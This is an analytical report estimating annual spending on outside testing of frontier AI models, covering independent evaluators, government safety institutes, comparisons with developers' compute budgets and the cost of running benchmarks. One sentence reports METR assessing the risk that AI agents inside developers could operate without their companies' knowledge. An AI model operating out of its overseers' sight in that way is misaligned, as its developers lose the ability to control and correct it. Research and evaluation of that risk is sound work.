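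The developer's compute bill already includes these tokens, whichever value one chooses for them. Adding them to METR's budget and then adding that budget to the developer's spending counts them twice.

Developers also give evaluators resources other than tokens. In October 2026 Anthropic provided equipment and office space for six METR employees and let them use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The equipment and office space must be worth little compared with the tokens. Access to internal systems may be worth far more to METR, but nobody sells it, so it has no market price.

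### Correcting for double counting

The best-known figures add up to $103 million: Canary's $38 million, METR's 2024 income of $13.6 million, Epoch AI's $22.7 million grant and FAR.AI's $28.7 million.

Annual spending is far lower than $103 million. METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, Epoch AI spent $5 million in 2025, and FAR.AI's grant averages $9.6 million a year. RAND's part of Canary, about $21 million, would add $4.2 million a year if spread over five years, or $7 million if spread over three. The total is $27 million to $30 million a year, for all kinds of work. Most of the difference is because the grants cover several years. The rest is mainly because METR's income, which may have included part of the Canary award, exceeded its spending.

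Adding up evaluators' incomes can also count the same money twice when one organisation gives a grant to another. Impala lists the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began, among METR's funders in 2024, so donations to the center could appear in both organisations' income. Impala puts METR's largest grant that year at more than $4.5 million but doesn't identify the giver. If it was the center, as much as a third of METR's income that year may have been money that donors first gave to the center.

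METR paid for MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed, in which AI agents have to recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. Adding the two organizations' expenses together therefore counts that money twice. UK AISI also funds METR, and the EU's AI Office pays it for technical help, so some public money will appear in both government and nonprofit totals. METR describes the European contract as a small part of its income. If governments supplied 5% of what METR spent in 2024, the overlap would be about $400,000.

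Apollo's change of legal form could also cause the same money to be counted more than once. The new company bought intellectual property from the old nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuer, and the nonprofit may use its remaining money to support other evaluators. One donation could then appear as the nonprofit's income, as its grant to another evaluator and as that evaluator's spending.

Excluding spending on work other than evaluation takes more judgement. GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research* calculates that 84% of METR's 2024 expenses, or $6.9 million, went on programmes rather than administration and fundraising. That is not the amount spent on evaluation, because METR's programmes include economic modelling and advice on companies' safety policies, and some administrative spending, such as on managers and an office, supports evaluations.

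Some of METR's work from March to June 2026 was clearly evaluation. It assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could operate without their companies' knowledge, and it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. It also released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of tests. Its survey of how far AI has automated programming was not evaluation. Overall, evaluation seems to make up between half and four-fifths of METR's work.

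### An annual range

The table applies these corrections to spending in 2026. It covers cash only and leaves out LMArena and other companies that mainly sell evaluations.

| Organisation | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| METR | $4.1 million (2024 spending, half on evaluation) | $16.0 million ($20 million of spending, four-fifths on evaluation) |
| RAND's part of Canary | $2.1 million (spread over five years, half on evaluation) | $7.0 million (spread over three years, all on evaluation) |
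| Epoch AI | $1.3 million (2025 spending, a quarter on evaluation) | $4.3 million (spending up another 70%, half on evaluation) |
| Apollo Research | $1.1 million (the public grant, spread over two years) | $4.0 million (half of an assumed $8 million) |
| FAR.AI | $0.5 million (Founders Pledge's grant only) | $2.9 million (that grant and a quarter of $9.6 million) |
| AVERI | $0 (no testing of models) | $1.9 million (half of $3.75 million) |
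| Others | $0.3 million (Apart Research and EvalEval) | $5.0 million (one round the size of the AI Safety Fund's) |
| Total | $9.4 million | $41.1 million |

The low total is probably too low, because it assumes that METR has not grown in two years and that almost no small groups exist beyond those named. The high total would be right only if every uncertain assumption were off in the same direction. About $20 million is a reasonable guess.

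METR accounts for about two-fifths of both totals, so its next tax return would narrow the range more than any other single document. Its 2025 return was due by mid-November 2026, even with the longest extension, and should soon be public.

The entries for Apollo and the small groups are the least well supported. The high estimate for Apollo assumes that it is about as large as METR was in 2024, and no published account supports or contradicts that. The allowance for the small groups has to cover university laboratories and specialist nonprofits, many of which test models as a sideline and have no separate budget for it.

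Free tokens could add several million dollars to either total. Including $10 million in free tokens and LMArena's $30 million would raise the high estimate to about $81 million, but developers pay for nearly all of that extra $40 million.

The range may also soon be out of date. If Epoch AI's October grant covers two years and half of it goes to evaluation, that grant alone would pay for $5.7 million of testing in 2027, more than the high estimate for all of Epoch AI's testing in 2026.

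## What government budgets provide for testing

Governments appear to spend about three times as much on testing frontier models as independent evaluators do, and the UK provides most of the government money. The UK AI Security Institute had a budget of £69.0 million for the year to March 2026. Congress allowed the institute's American counterpart up to $10 million for the fiscal year that began in October 2025.

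Both sums also have to cover work other than testing, and an agency can end the year with much of its budget unspent.

### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI began as a taskforce, for which the British government announced £100 million in April 2023. This was a starting fund for no fixed number of years, though people still quote it as if it were the institute's annual budget. Part of the fund's original purpose was to help Britain build and use its own large AI models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Ministers then promised to maintain its 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, if it could show it still needed the money.

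UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, which revised its spending plans partway through the year, put the institute's research and development budget at £69.0 million, £3.0 million above the initial allocation. The £66 million that UK AISI gives on its website matches the initial allocation.

The institute's budget was about 0.5% of DSIT's £13.6 billion for research and development. In the same year, DSIT had to find £95 million for a late payment on a weather-forecasting supercomputer, which was more than the institute's budget.

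The institute was already testing models in 2024, but DSIT's table implies that it spent nothing in 2024–25, because DSIT treats it as having begun in April 2025. The money for the earlier work must have appeared elsewhere in the accounts. DSIT notes that the table is background information, not a firm spending commitment. The table covers only research and development, so some administrative and policy staff may be paid from another budget.

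Grants are the easiest item to separate from testing. UK AISI mentions more than £15 million of them but gives no period. If it paid all £15 million in one year, £54 million was left for everything else, or £64 million if it spread the payments over three years. Some of the grant money may not be its own, since UK AISI says it can "mobilize" it.

The institute's largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, combines public and private money. It pays for research on making AI systems behave as intended, not for testing them. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at over £27 million, for about 60 projects. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of this, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also backers. Adding the £27 million to the institute's budget would therefore overstate public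 spending on testing.

The money UK AISI has left after grants pays for both testing and its own research into solutions. Of the seven research areas it gives as examples, four (cyber attacks, safeguards, autonomy and influence over people) mostly involve measuring what models can do, while three (alignment, control and resilience) lean more towards solutions. If testing takes between half and four-fifths of the remaining money, the institute spends between £27 million and £51 million a year on it.

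UK AISI's computing could add to this. The institute has priority access to public supercomputers that cost over £1.5 billion, but it shares them with other researchers and doesn't publish how much it uses. If the machines last five years, they cost about £300 million a year, so each 1% of their capacity that the institute uses is worth about £3 million a year.

### How American money reaches the testing centre

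CAISI, the American centre, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. By November 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Congress funds programmes in two steps. An authorisation is a law that creates or renews a programme and usually states how much Congress may later provide for it. An appropriation is a law that lets an agency commit money from the Treasury, so an agency with a $20 million authorisation but no appropriation has nothing to spend. Congress often appropriates less than it has authorised. It can also fund a body that has no authorising law of its own, as it did with CAISI in fiscal year 2026.

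The agency then has to commit, or "obligate," the money by hiring people or signing contracts, and it pays the bills later. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists an appropriation of $51.0 million for all the agency's AI work in fiscal 2025 but obligations of only $38.2 million, or three-quarters of that. Vacancies probably explain part of the gap, since NIST had 81 AI posts but the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff.

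Unused money can carry over. For fiscal 2026, NIST expected to obligate $70.0 million on AI, although its new appropriation was $56.0 million. Treating appropriations as spending would overstate NIST's AI work in 2025 by a third and, if NIST's plan held, understate it in 2026.

Delays in Congress also shorten the time available to spend the money. Fiscal 2026 began on 1 October 2025, but the appropriations became law only on 23 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

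### Which figure is right for the centre

Published figures for the American centre run from $10 million to $100 million. Most of them are correct, but they measure different things.

The $10 million comes from the statement that accompanied the 2026 appropriations. As quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the statement gives "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI work and "up to" $10 million to the centre. The $55 million includes the centre's money, so adding the two would count it twice. The rest pays for work such as guidelines, technical standards and research on how to measure AI systems, and some of this helps evaluators without being evaluation.

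The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives the centre's operating budget as $15 million. This is the $10 million appropriation plus half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. IFP counts half because the loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026. The total is a fair estimate of what the centre could spend in 2026, though it assumes the loan was split evenly between the two years. NIST reports a $4.3 million transfer for "IT modernization" in 2025, probably the first part of the loan, and lists no such transfer for 2026.

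NIST itself says the centre has a base of $11 million, but doesn't explain the extra million. Inflation is unlikely to account for all of it, because the adjustment for NIST's entire AI programme was $0.9 million.

| Figure | What it is | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Maximum for the centre in fiscal 2026 | Appropriated |
| $11 million | NIST's figure for the centre's existing base | Starting point for the 2027 request |
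| $15 million | The $10 million plus half of the loan | IFP's estimate for fiscal 2026 |
| $20 million a year | Authorisation for fiscal 2027 to 2032 | In a bill that a House committee approved in June 2026 |
| $27 million | The president's request for fiscal 2027 | Requested |
| $55 million | Minimum for all of NIST's AI work in fiscal 2026 | Appropriated |
| $100 million a year | Larger authorisation for the centre | Proposed and withdrawn in June 2026 |

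The $15 million figure is the best of these for comparing the centre with UK AISI in 2026. The $55 million figure is too broad and would make the two countries' budgets look much closer than they are.

If the US gave its centre the same share of government spending as Britain does, it would spend roughly $360 million a year, 24 times what the American centre had in 2026. Britain spends £69 million on its centre out of about £1.35 trillion in annual public spending, and American federal spending is about $7 trillion a year. IFP calculates $850 million, which is too high by these figures, though it may have used a narrower measure of British spending.

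### The House bill and the 2027 budget

No law establishes the centre, so an administration can rename it or change its duties without Congress's approval. A bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, would establish it in law and authorise $20 million a year for six years. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It then still needed to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the president.

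Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient. He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year but withdrew it, and the bill left the committee without the increase. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but worried that settling the number too early could hurt the bill's chances. Obernolte conceded that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed.

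For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $27 million, which is more than the bill would authorise and $16 million above the $11 million base. This was the only programme increase in NIST's request. The total request fell from $1.85 billion to $854 million, though most of the fall came from dropping one-off projects that members of Congress had added.

NIST says it would spend about $11 million of the extra $16 million on rapid testing of American and foreign models for their abilities, weaknesses and the threats they pose to national security. The other $5 million would go to research and published evaluations, with the stated aim of promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". Of the total increase, $5.1 million would go to pay and benefits, $3.0 million to research contracts and $1.8 million to equipment.

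NIST also set a target of eight published testing reports on frontier models in 2027 with the $16 million increase, compared with four without it. By 2029 the numbers would be twelve and five. The increase comes to $4 million for each extra report in 2027, but it would also pay for research and for tests that NIST never publishes, so this figure is not the price of an evaluation.

Congress had not settled the matter by late November. The House bill would provide $725 million for NIST's research account, excluding local projects, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. That is $4 million less than the administration wanted. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on 12 November. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary of that bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole and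 no separate figure for the centre.

Meanwhile, funding comes from a continuing resolution, a temporary law that generally keeps agencies at the previous year's level. It expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Because the loan covered only 2025 and 2026, the centre may have started fiscal 2027 with a third less to spend than the year before.

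The administration has other ways to find money. IFP points out that about 70% of NIST's main research account is flexible and that other agencies could pay the centre to run evaluations for them. However, the 2026 appropriations limit NIST's flexibility by requiring an agency to get approval from the congressional committees before it takes money from any listed programme.

### The centre's position in late 2026

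By November, the centre had problems that more money would not fix. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre had no permanent leader. In April, the Commerce Department's new director of the centre lost the job within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as well. Other staff have also left.

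The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It may still have been testing models, but other evaluators can't check or build on results they never see, and only published reports count towards NIST's own target.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, leaving the centre with a larger budget and outsiders with less reason to trust its results.

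The Associated Press puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. That ratio is close if only the appropriation is counted. At $1.30 to the pound, UK AISI's budget is about $90 million, nine times the American appropriation and six times the $15 million that includes the loan.

### Europe, Canada and Singapore

The EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission. The Commission's general budget covers the office's staff, so the office's testing budget is hard to isolate. The office also buys outside help, and in 2025 the Commission sought bids for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety, including tests for several kinds of serious risk.

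Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its AI Safety Institute in 2024. Singapore made an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre, its AI safety institute. The centre had received S$50 million in 2022, before it took on that role, and the money covers many technologies besides frontier AI.

| Body | Official sum | Year or period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £69.0 million | April 2025 to March 2026 | Research and development, including testing |
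| US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | Up to $10 million | October 2025 to September 2026 | Testing, research and standards |
| EU AI Office | About €9 million | 2025 tender, for several years' work | Outside technical help only |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | All the institute's work, including research grants |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | Awarded in 2022 for several years | Research on trustworthy technology in general |

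Canada's funding averages C$10 million a year, about US$7 million. Japan, South Korea and India also have institutes, but these belong to larger public bodies or programmes, whose budgets would be a poor guide to what each institute spends on testing.

### Spending that budgets leave out

Public budgets are good evidence of legal commitments. For example, a public official document sets the $10 million limit on the American centre and makes clear that the centre has no right to the full amount. But budgets are much worse evidence of how much testing a government does.

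Staff on loan are one reason a budget can understate what is spent on testing. An American agency can lend an employee to another agency and keep paying the salary, so the work doesn't come out of the borrower's budget. IFP estimates that the full cost of a technical employee at the centre is about $350,000 a year. At that rate, ten borrowed specialists would be worth $3.5 million a year, over a third of the centre's appropriation, but the appropriation would not include that amount.

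Secret work is probably a bigger omission. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre the lead on unclassified evaluations of security risks, and has it coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires secret knowledge, so those departments presumably do and pay for much of that work. Their budgets are much larger than NIST's. A small programme in one of them could double American public spending on testing, and might not appear in the public accounts.

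UK AISI's budget leaves out the shared supercomputers it uses, which are funded from another budget, and any testing or staff that British intelligence agencies may provide. It also leaves out the help that developers give for free, including access to models before release.

For these reasons the figures understate governments' testing capacity, probably most of all in the US. Comparing UK AISI with the American centre may therefore be a poor guide to how much testing the two governments do.

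### A total for governments

The table shows estimated annual government spending on testing in US dollars, converted at assumed rates of $1.30 to the pound, $1.15 to the euro, $0.72 to the Canadian dollar and $0.77 to the Singapore dollar. It leaves out borrowed staff, secret work and shared computing.

| Body | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | $35.1 million (half of £54 million) | $66.6 million (four-fifths of £64 million) |
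| US centre | $5.0 million (half of the appropriation) | $15.0 million (the appropriation and half the loan, all on testing) |
| EU AI Office | $1.7 million (the tender spread over three years, half on testing) | $3.5 million (the same, all on testing) |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | $1.8 million (a quarter of the yearly average) | $3.6 million (half of it) |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | $0.8 million (a tenth of the award spread over five years) | $3.9 million (half of it) |
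| Other countries | $0 | $10.0 million (an allowance) |
| Total | $44.4 million | $102.6 million |

A reasonable guess is that government budgets provide around $65 million for testing, compared with about $20 million for independent evaluators. The two figures overlap slightly because some public money pays for METR's work.

UK AISI makes up 79% of the low total and 65% of the high one. The shares of each budget that go to testing are guesses. For UK AISI, this uncertainty creates a gap of $31.5 million between the low and high estimates, which is more than the $27 million the administration wants for the American centre in 2027. The allowance for other countries is even less certain, because it covers Japan, South Korea, India and every government not in the table.

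If Congress grants the full request, the American centre will have $12 million more than it had in 2026. That would raise the high total by about 12%, if the centre can hire the people to use the money.

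## Published comparisons and a recalculation with current figures

The estimates for governments and independent evaluators add up to about $85 million a year for outside testing of frontier models, with a range of $54 million to $144 million.

People who say that testing is severely underfunded usually cite other figures, some of which cover AI safety work in general, of which testing is only a part.

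### The $133 million comparison

The best-known comparison comes from Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, an annual review he publishes through his venture capital firm, Air Street Capital. When the 2025 edition came out in October, the firm's newsletter, Air Street Press (2025), put that year's spending by "all 11 major US safety orgs" at $133 million, less than frontier labs "burn in a day".

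The newsletter named neither the organisations nor the labs. The 11 organisations' average budget is $12.1 million, well above the $8.2 million that METR spent in 2024 or the $5 million that Epoch AI spent in 2025. The list must therefore include several larger groups, which probably do more research or policy work than testing. Even the high estimate of independent evaluators' worldwide spending on testing in 2026, $41 million, is less than a third of the 11 organisations' combined $133 million. Because the comparison covers safety organisations, using it as a figure for evaluation overstates evaluators' funding.

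Another possible list is the membership of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organisations that promotes independent evaluation. It would cause a similar problem, because members such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, also do a lot of other work. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of the members have close ties to the AI industry and to the same charitable donors. If he is right, spending outside the companies is a poor measure of how independent the testing is.

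The other half of the comparison depends on which labs one counts and what "burn" means. Spending $133 million a day comes to $48.5 billion a year. The table compares some possible measures with that figure.

| Spending | Amount | Average per day | How long $133 million would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's total expenses, 2025 | $9.7 billion | $27 million | 5 days |
| OpenAI's compute, 2025 | about $16.7 billion | $46 million | 2.9 days |
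| US private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $783 million | 4 hours |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion | $109 million | 1.2 days |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's total costs, third quarter of 2026 | $41.0 billion | $446 million | 7 hours |
| Four US cloud companies' capital spending, 2026 | $733 billion | $2.0 billion | 1.6 hours |

The OpenAI figure for 2025 is a third of the $50 billion that the company expected to spend on compute in 2026.

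Neither company seems to have come close to spending $48.5 billion on its own in 2025. The two amounts in the table add up to $26.4 billion. The other $22.1 billion would have to come from OpenAI's salaries and other costs, and from Google, Meta and the smaller developers. That is plausible, though Google's and Meta's accounts don't show it. Another website's summary of Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report 2025* refers to what leading labs "collectively" spend in a day, so Benaich probably meant the combined spending of several companies.

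Investors normally use "burn" to mean the amount by which a company's spending exceeds its income. By that definition, the claim was probably false. Even in the third quarter of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were far larger, their combined operating losses averaged about $125 million a day.

By then Anthropic's compute bill alone was approaching the $133 million mark:

$10 billion ÷ 92 days = $108.7 million a day

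The bill was slightly under $10 billion, so the true figure is slightly lower. Anthropic's total operating expenses were $17.5 billion for the quarter, or $190 million a day. That is more than the $133 million the 11 safety organisations spent in all of 2025, but they have presumably grown since. If all of them grew by 70%, as Epoch AI did in 2025, they would spend $226 million in 2026. That is more than Anthropic spends in a day, but well below what Anthropic and OpenAI together spend in a day.

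Using broader totals for AI spending would exaggerate the gap between training and evaluation. The $285.9 billion of private investment reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) went to AI companies of every kind, few of which train frontier models. Capital spending is even less suitable, because much of it buys buildings and chips that will last for years and will run models for customers as well as train them. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that analysts expected more than $600 billion of capital spending on AI in the US this year, and Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* (2026) puts the planned capital spending of four cloud companies at roughly $733 billion.

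Benaich introduces the 2026 edition without updating the $133 million comparison, and his retrospective page on the previous edition, *State of AI Report 2025* (2025), omits it from its account of safety. Anyone who quotes the comparison now is quoting a forecast of 2025 budgets, made when developers were spending much less.

### Russell's and Mollick's ratios

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is usually credited with the claim that spending on making AI more powerful exceeds spending on making it safe by 10,000 to 1. People who repeat the ratio seldom give a year or a calculation, so the only way to check it is to work out which figures would produce it.

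The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) estimates global spending on AI safety at just over $100 million in 2024. Ten thousand times that is a little over $1 trillion, more than the four cloud companies plan to invest in 2026. US private investment in 2025 was about 2,150 times the $133 million for the same year.

Russell's ratio therefore looks too high, probably several times too high, but it may be roughly right if one counts all spending on data centres. Also counting the safety researchers whom developers employ would lower the ratio, because the $133 million covers only outside groups.

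The 10,000 to 1 ratio, whether or not it is accurate, covers safety work as a whole. Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk to other safety researchers, argued for designing systems that are safe by construction instead of building them first and testing them afterwards, so testing is not the part of safety work he most wants to expand. The gap for outside evaluation is much smaller. OpenAI and Anthropic spend roughly 470 times as much on R&D compute as is spent on outside evaluation, and roughly 1,900 times as much in total.

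Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, compared spending on training with spending on evaluation in a February post. gentic.news' *The Billion-Dollar Blind Spot* (2026), an AI-generated article, quotes the post: "Billions of dollars going to training, thousands of dollars going to independent benchmarking." Taken literally, that is a ratio of about a million to one.

The first half of Mollick's statement is right, but the second is too low by a factor of thousands if it means total spending. METR alone spends millions, and the article mentions independent evaluators with budgets in the low millions. Mollick was writing a social media post rather than an estimate, and may have been thinking of the many academics who run benchmarks on small grants. Thousands of dollars might also be about right for running one set of benchmarks on one model. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports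 that startups and university laboratories were already struggling with such bills when the testing company Artificial Analysis published its own costs.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), for which the nonprofit had experts grade AI companies, contains a vaguer version of the complaint. One reviewer trusted the companies less because of their "minimal" investment in outside evaluations. The reviewer gave no amount and was judging what developers pay outsiders, whereas most of the $85 million comes from governments and donors.

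### The ratios in 2026

A better comparison would use an estimate of what developers spend on building models in the same year. In 2026, OpenAI is expected to spend $50 billion on compute, and Anthropic would spend about $29 billion if its fourth quarter matches its third, for a total of about $79 billion.

Total spending in the table is the two companies' third-quarter costs multiplied by four. The share that goes to R&D is unknown. It was about 60% at Anthropic in 2025 and may have fallen since, so it is assumed to be half, or about $40 billion. Final training runs are assumed to take a tenth of R&D compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024.

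| Spending on building models | Amount | Outside evaluation at $54 million | At $85 million | At $144 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's final runs, 2024 | $480 million | 11% | 18% | 30% |
| OpenAI's R&D compute, 2024 | $5 billion | 1.1% | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's final runs, 2026 | $4 billion | 1.3% | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's R&D compute, 2026 | $40 billion | 0.13% | 0.21% | 0.36% |
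| OpenAI's and Anthropic's total spending, third-quarter 2026 rate | $164 billion | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.09% |

The top two rows divide current evaluation spending by what one company spent on building models in 2024, the latest year with a published estimate for final training runs at a frontier developer. They overstate the 2024 ratio because evaluators had less money then.

Even the 2026 rows compare spending over different periods. UK AISI's budget, the largest item on the evaluation side, covers April 2025 to March 2026, so its midpoint is nine months earlier than that of calendar year 2026. In nine months, compute spending grows 2.3-fold if it triples each year, like OpenAI's, and 2.8-fold if it quadruples, like Anthropic's. UK AISI's share would therefore more than double if its budget were compared with what developers spent during the same financial year. The last row has the opposite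 problem, because costs in the third quarter were probably higher than the average for the year.

The result also depends on how much of the two companies' compute spending goes to R&D. A third would be $26 billion, and 60% would be $47 billion. Outside evaluation is then between 0.11% and 0.55% of R&D compute spending, under the least and most favourable combinations of assumptions. If every evaluator's budget figure were nine months out of date and the budgets had since grown 2.8-fold, the higher share would be about 1.5%.

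Counting two other omitted items, $10 million of free tokens and LMArena's $30 million of revenue, would raise the most favourable figure from 0.55% to 0.7%. Secret government testing could raise it further, but it would have to cost about $315 million a year to bring the middle estimate up to 1%. The table also leaves out spending by Google, Meta and Chinese developers, although outside evaluators test their models too. Including that spending would lower every ratio, perhaps by a lot.

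Outside evaluation costs very little compared with developing frontier models. Without a correction for dates, it is below 1% of spending on R&D compute under every combination of these assumptions, and with the harshest correction it is still below 2%. A year of outside testing, for every model and in every country, costs as much as OpenAI and Anthropic together spend in three to eight hours, which is less than a thousandth of their total annual spending.

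It is much less certain that outside evaluation is tiny compared with final training runs. If those runs take 10% to 23% of R&D compute, the two companies' final runs in 2026 cost $2.6 billion to $11 billion, and outside evaluation costs 0.5% to 5.5% as much. A year of outside testing costs 17% as much as a single $500 million run, although evaluators spread that money over dozens of models.

### How much in-house testing would change the answer

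None of these ratios includes developers' spending on in-house testing. The table adds that spending to the middle estimate, assuming $40 billion of R&D compute and leaving out the salaries of in-house testers.

| Share of R&D compute used for in-house testing | In-house testing | All testing | All testing as a share of R&D compute | Outside share of all testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $85 million | 0.2% | 100% |
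| 0.1% | $40 million | $125 million | 0.3% | 68% |
| 1% | $400 million | $485 million | 1.2% | 18% |
| 5% | $2 billion | $2.1 billion | 5.2% | 4% |

OpenAI and Anthropic are the larger spenders on testing if they use more than about 0.2% of their R&D compute for it. That share is so small that it would be surprising if they used less.

The claim that all evaluation, in-house and outside, costs less than 1% of R&D compute is also easy to overturn. It would be false if in-house testing cost more than about $315 million, or 0.8% of the two companies' R&D compute. Under the other assumptions about evaluation and computing, this threshold is between 0.45% and 0.9%. For all testing to cost as much as the final training runs, in-house testing would have to reach $3.9 billion, nearly a tenth of R&D compute. That seems unlikely unless one counts every check that engineers make during training.

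The answer could depend entirely on how evaluation is defined. If the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments counted as evaluation, total testing spending would rise to at least 2.7% of R&D compute, but outside evaluators would still have the same $85 million.

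## What it costs to run an evaluation

Running an existing test on one new model usually costs between $20 and $10,000 in computing. Building a new test can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, mostly for specialists' time. The roughly $85 million a year that goes to outside evaluation would pay for 8,500 runs at $10,000 each, far more than anyone needs, so any shortage must come from other costs.

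### The formula

The computing cost of testing one model is:

running cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

The full cost of a new test includes people's work as well:

total cost = running cost + task design + human comparison + expert review

Task design and human comparison are mostly one-off costs, which an evaluator can spread over every model it later tests. It has to pay for running the evaluation and for expert review again with each model.

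The best public record of running costs comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares AI agents on standard benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 attempts at tasks, using nine models and nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each. The attempts used about 2.5 billion tokens, or 115,000 each, at an average of $16 per million.

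Prices varied widely around that average. In September 2025, Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, while Google charged $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### What published tests have cost

The table shows the cost of running one model or agent through a whole test once, as compiled in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

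| Test | What the model or agent does | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customers' requests | $0.31 to $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 software faults | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that require web searches | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| RE-Bench | Attempts seven AI research tasks | $140 to $840 |
| The Well | Learns to simulate 16 kinds of physical and biological system | about $2,400 |
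| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduces 20 research papers | about $9,500 |
| HELM (2022) | Answers questions in 42 categories | $85 to $10,926 |

The often-quoted $2,829 is the cost of the most expensive GAIA run on record at HAL. It does not account for the discount developers give for text a model has recently processed. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median of $140 for GAIA runs. Across seven HAL benchmarks, the median cost ranged from $22 to $276, and testing one agent on all seven cost about $800.

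Part of the variation in cost comes from the scaffold around the model. A project called Exgentic spent $22,000 running different combinations of models and scaffolds on identical tasks, and the most expensive cost 33 times as much as the cheapest. Spending more doesn't reliably improve results. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, one combination cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%.

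Safety evaluators want to know the most a model can do, but they can't tell in advance which set-up will show this, so they may have to pay for several. Giving a model more time to reason doesn't reliably improve its performance, since Kapoor and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons.

### Why agents cost more than questions

In a question-and-answer test, the model reads a question and writes an answer, often in a few hundred tokens. In an agent test, the model works in a loop. It chooses an action, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to a transcript, and the model rereads the transcript before choosing its next action.

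If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens and the model rereads the whole transcript at every step, it reads 2.55 million tokens in total, although the finished transcript is only 100,000 tokens long. With 100 steps it reads 10.1 million, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading. The discount for repeated text lowers the cost, but a long task still costs far more than a question.

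Grading can be expensive too. PaperBench uses a second AI model to grade each attempt against a detailed list of criteria. Running the agent on all 20 papers cost about $8,000, and grading with a small model added $1,320. Grading with OpenAI's larger o1 would have cost about $16,600, about twice as much as running the agent.

Some tests require training a model from scratch, so the number of tokens hardly matters. The Well's 80 training runs for each architecture, or model design, cover 16 datasets with five settings each, and every run occupies one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip:

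16 datasets × 5 settings × 12 hours = 960 chip-hours

At $2.50 an hour, that comes to $2,400. Comparing four architectures takes 3,840 chip-hours and costs $9,600.

### Why shrinking a benchmark works better for questions

Question-and-answer tests were once expensive as well. HELM, a large collection of them that Stanford researchers released in 2022, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. Other researchers then found they could cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Another group used 100 of the 14,000 questions in a test called MMLU to estimate scores on the full test, with an error of about 2%. Many questions in these tests are redundant, because a model that gets one right usually gets similar ones right too.

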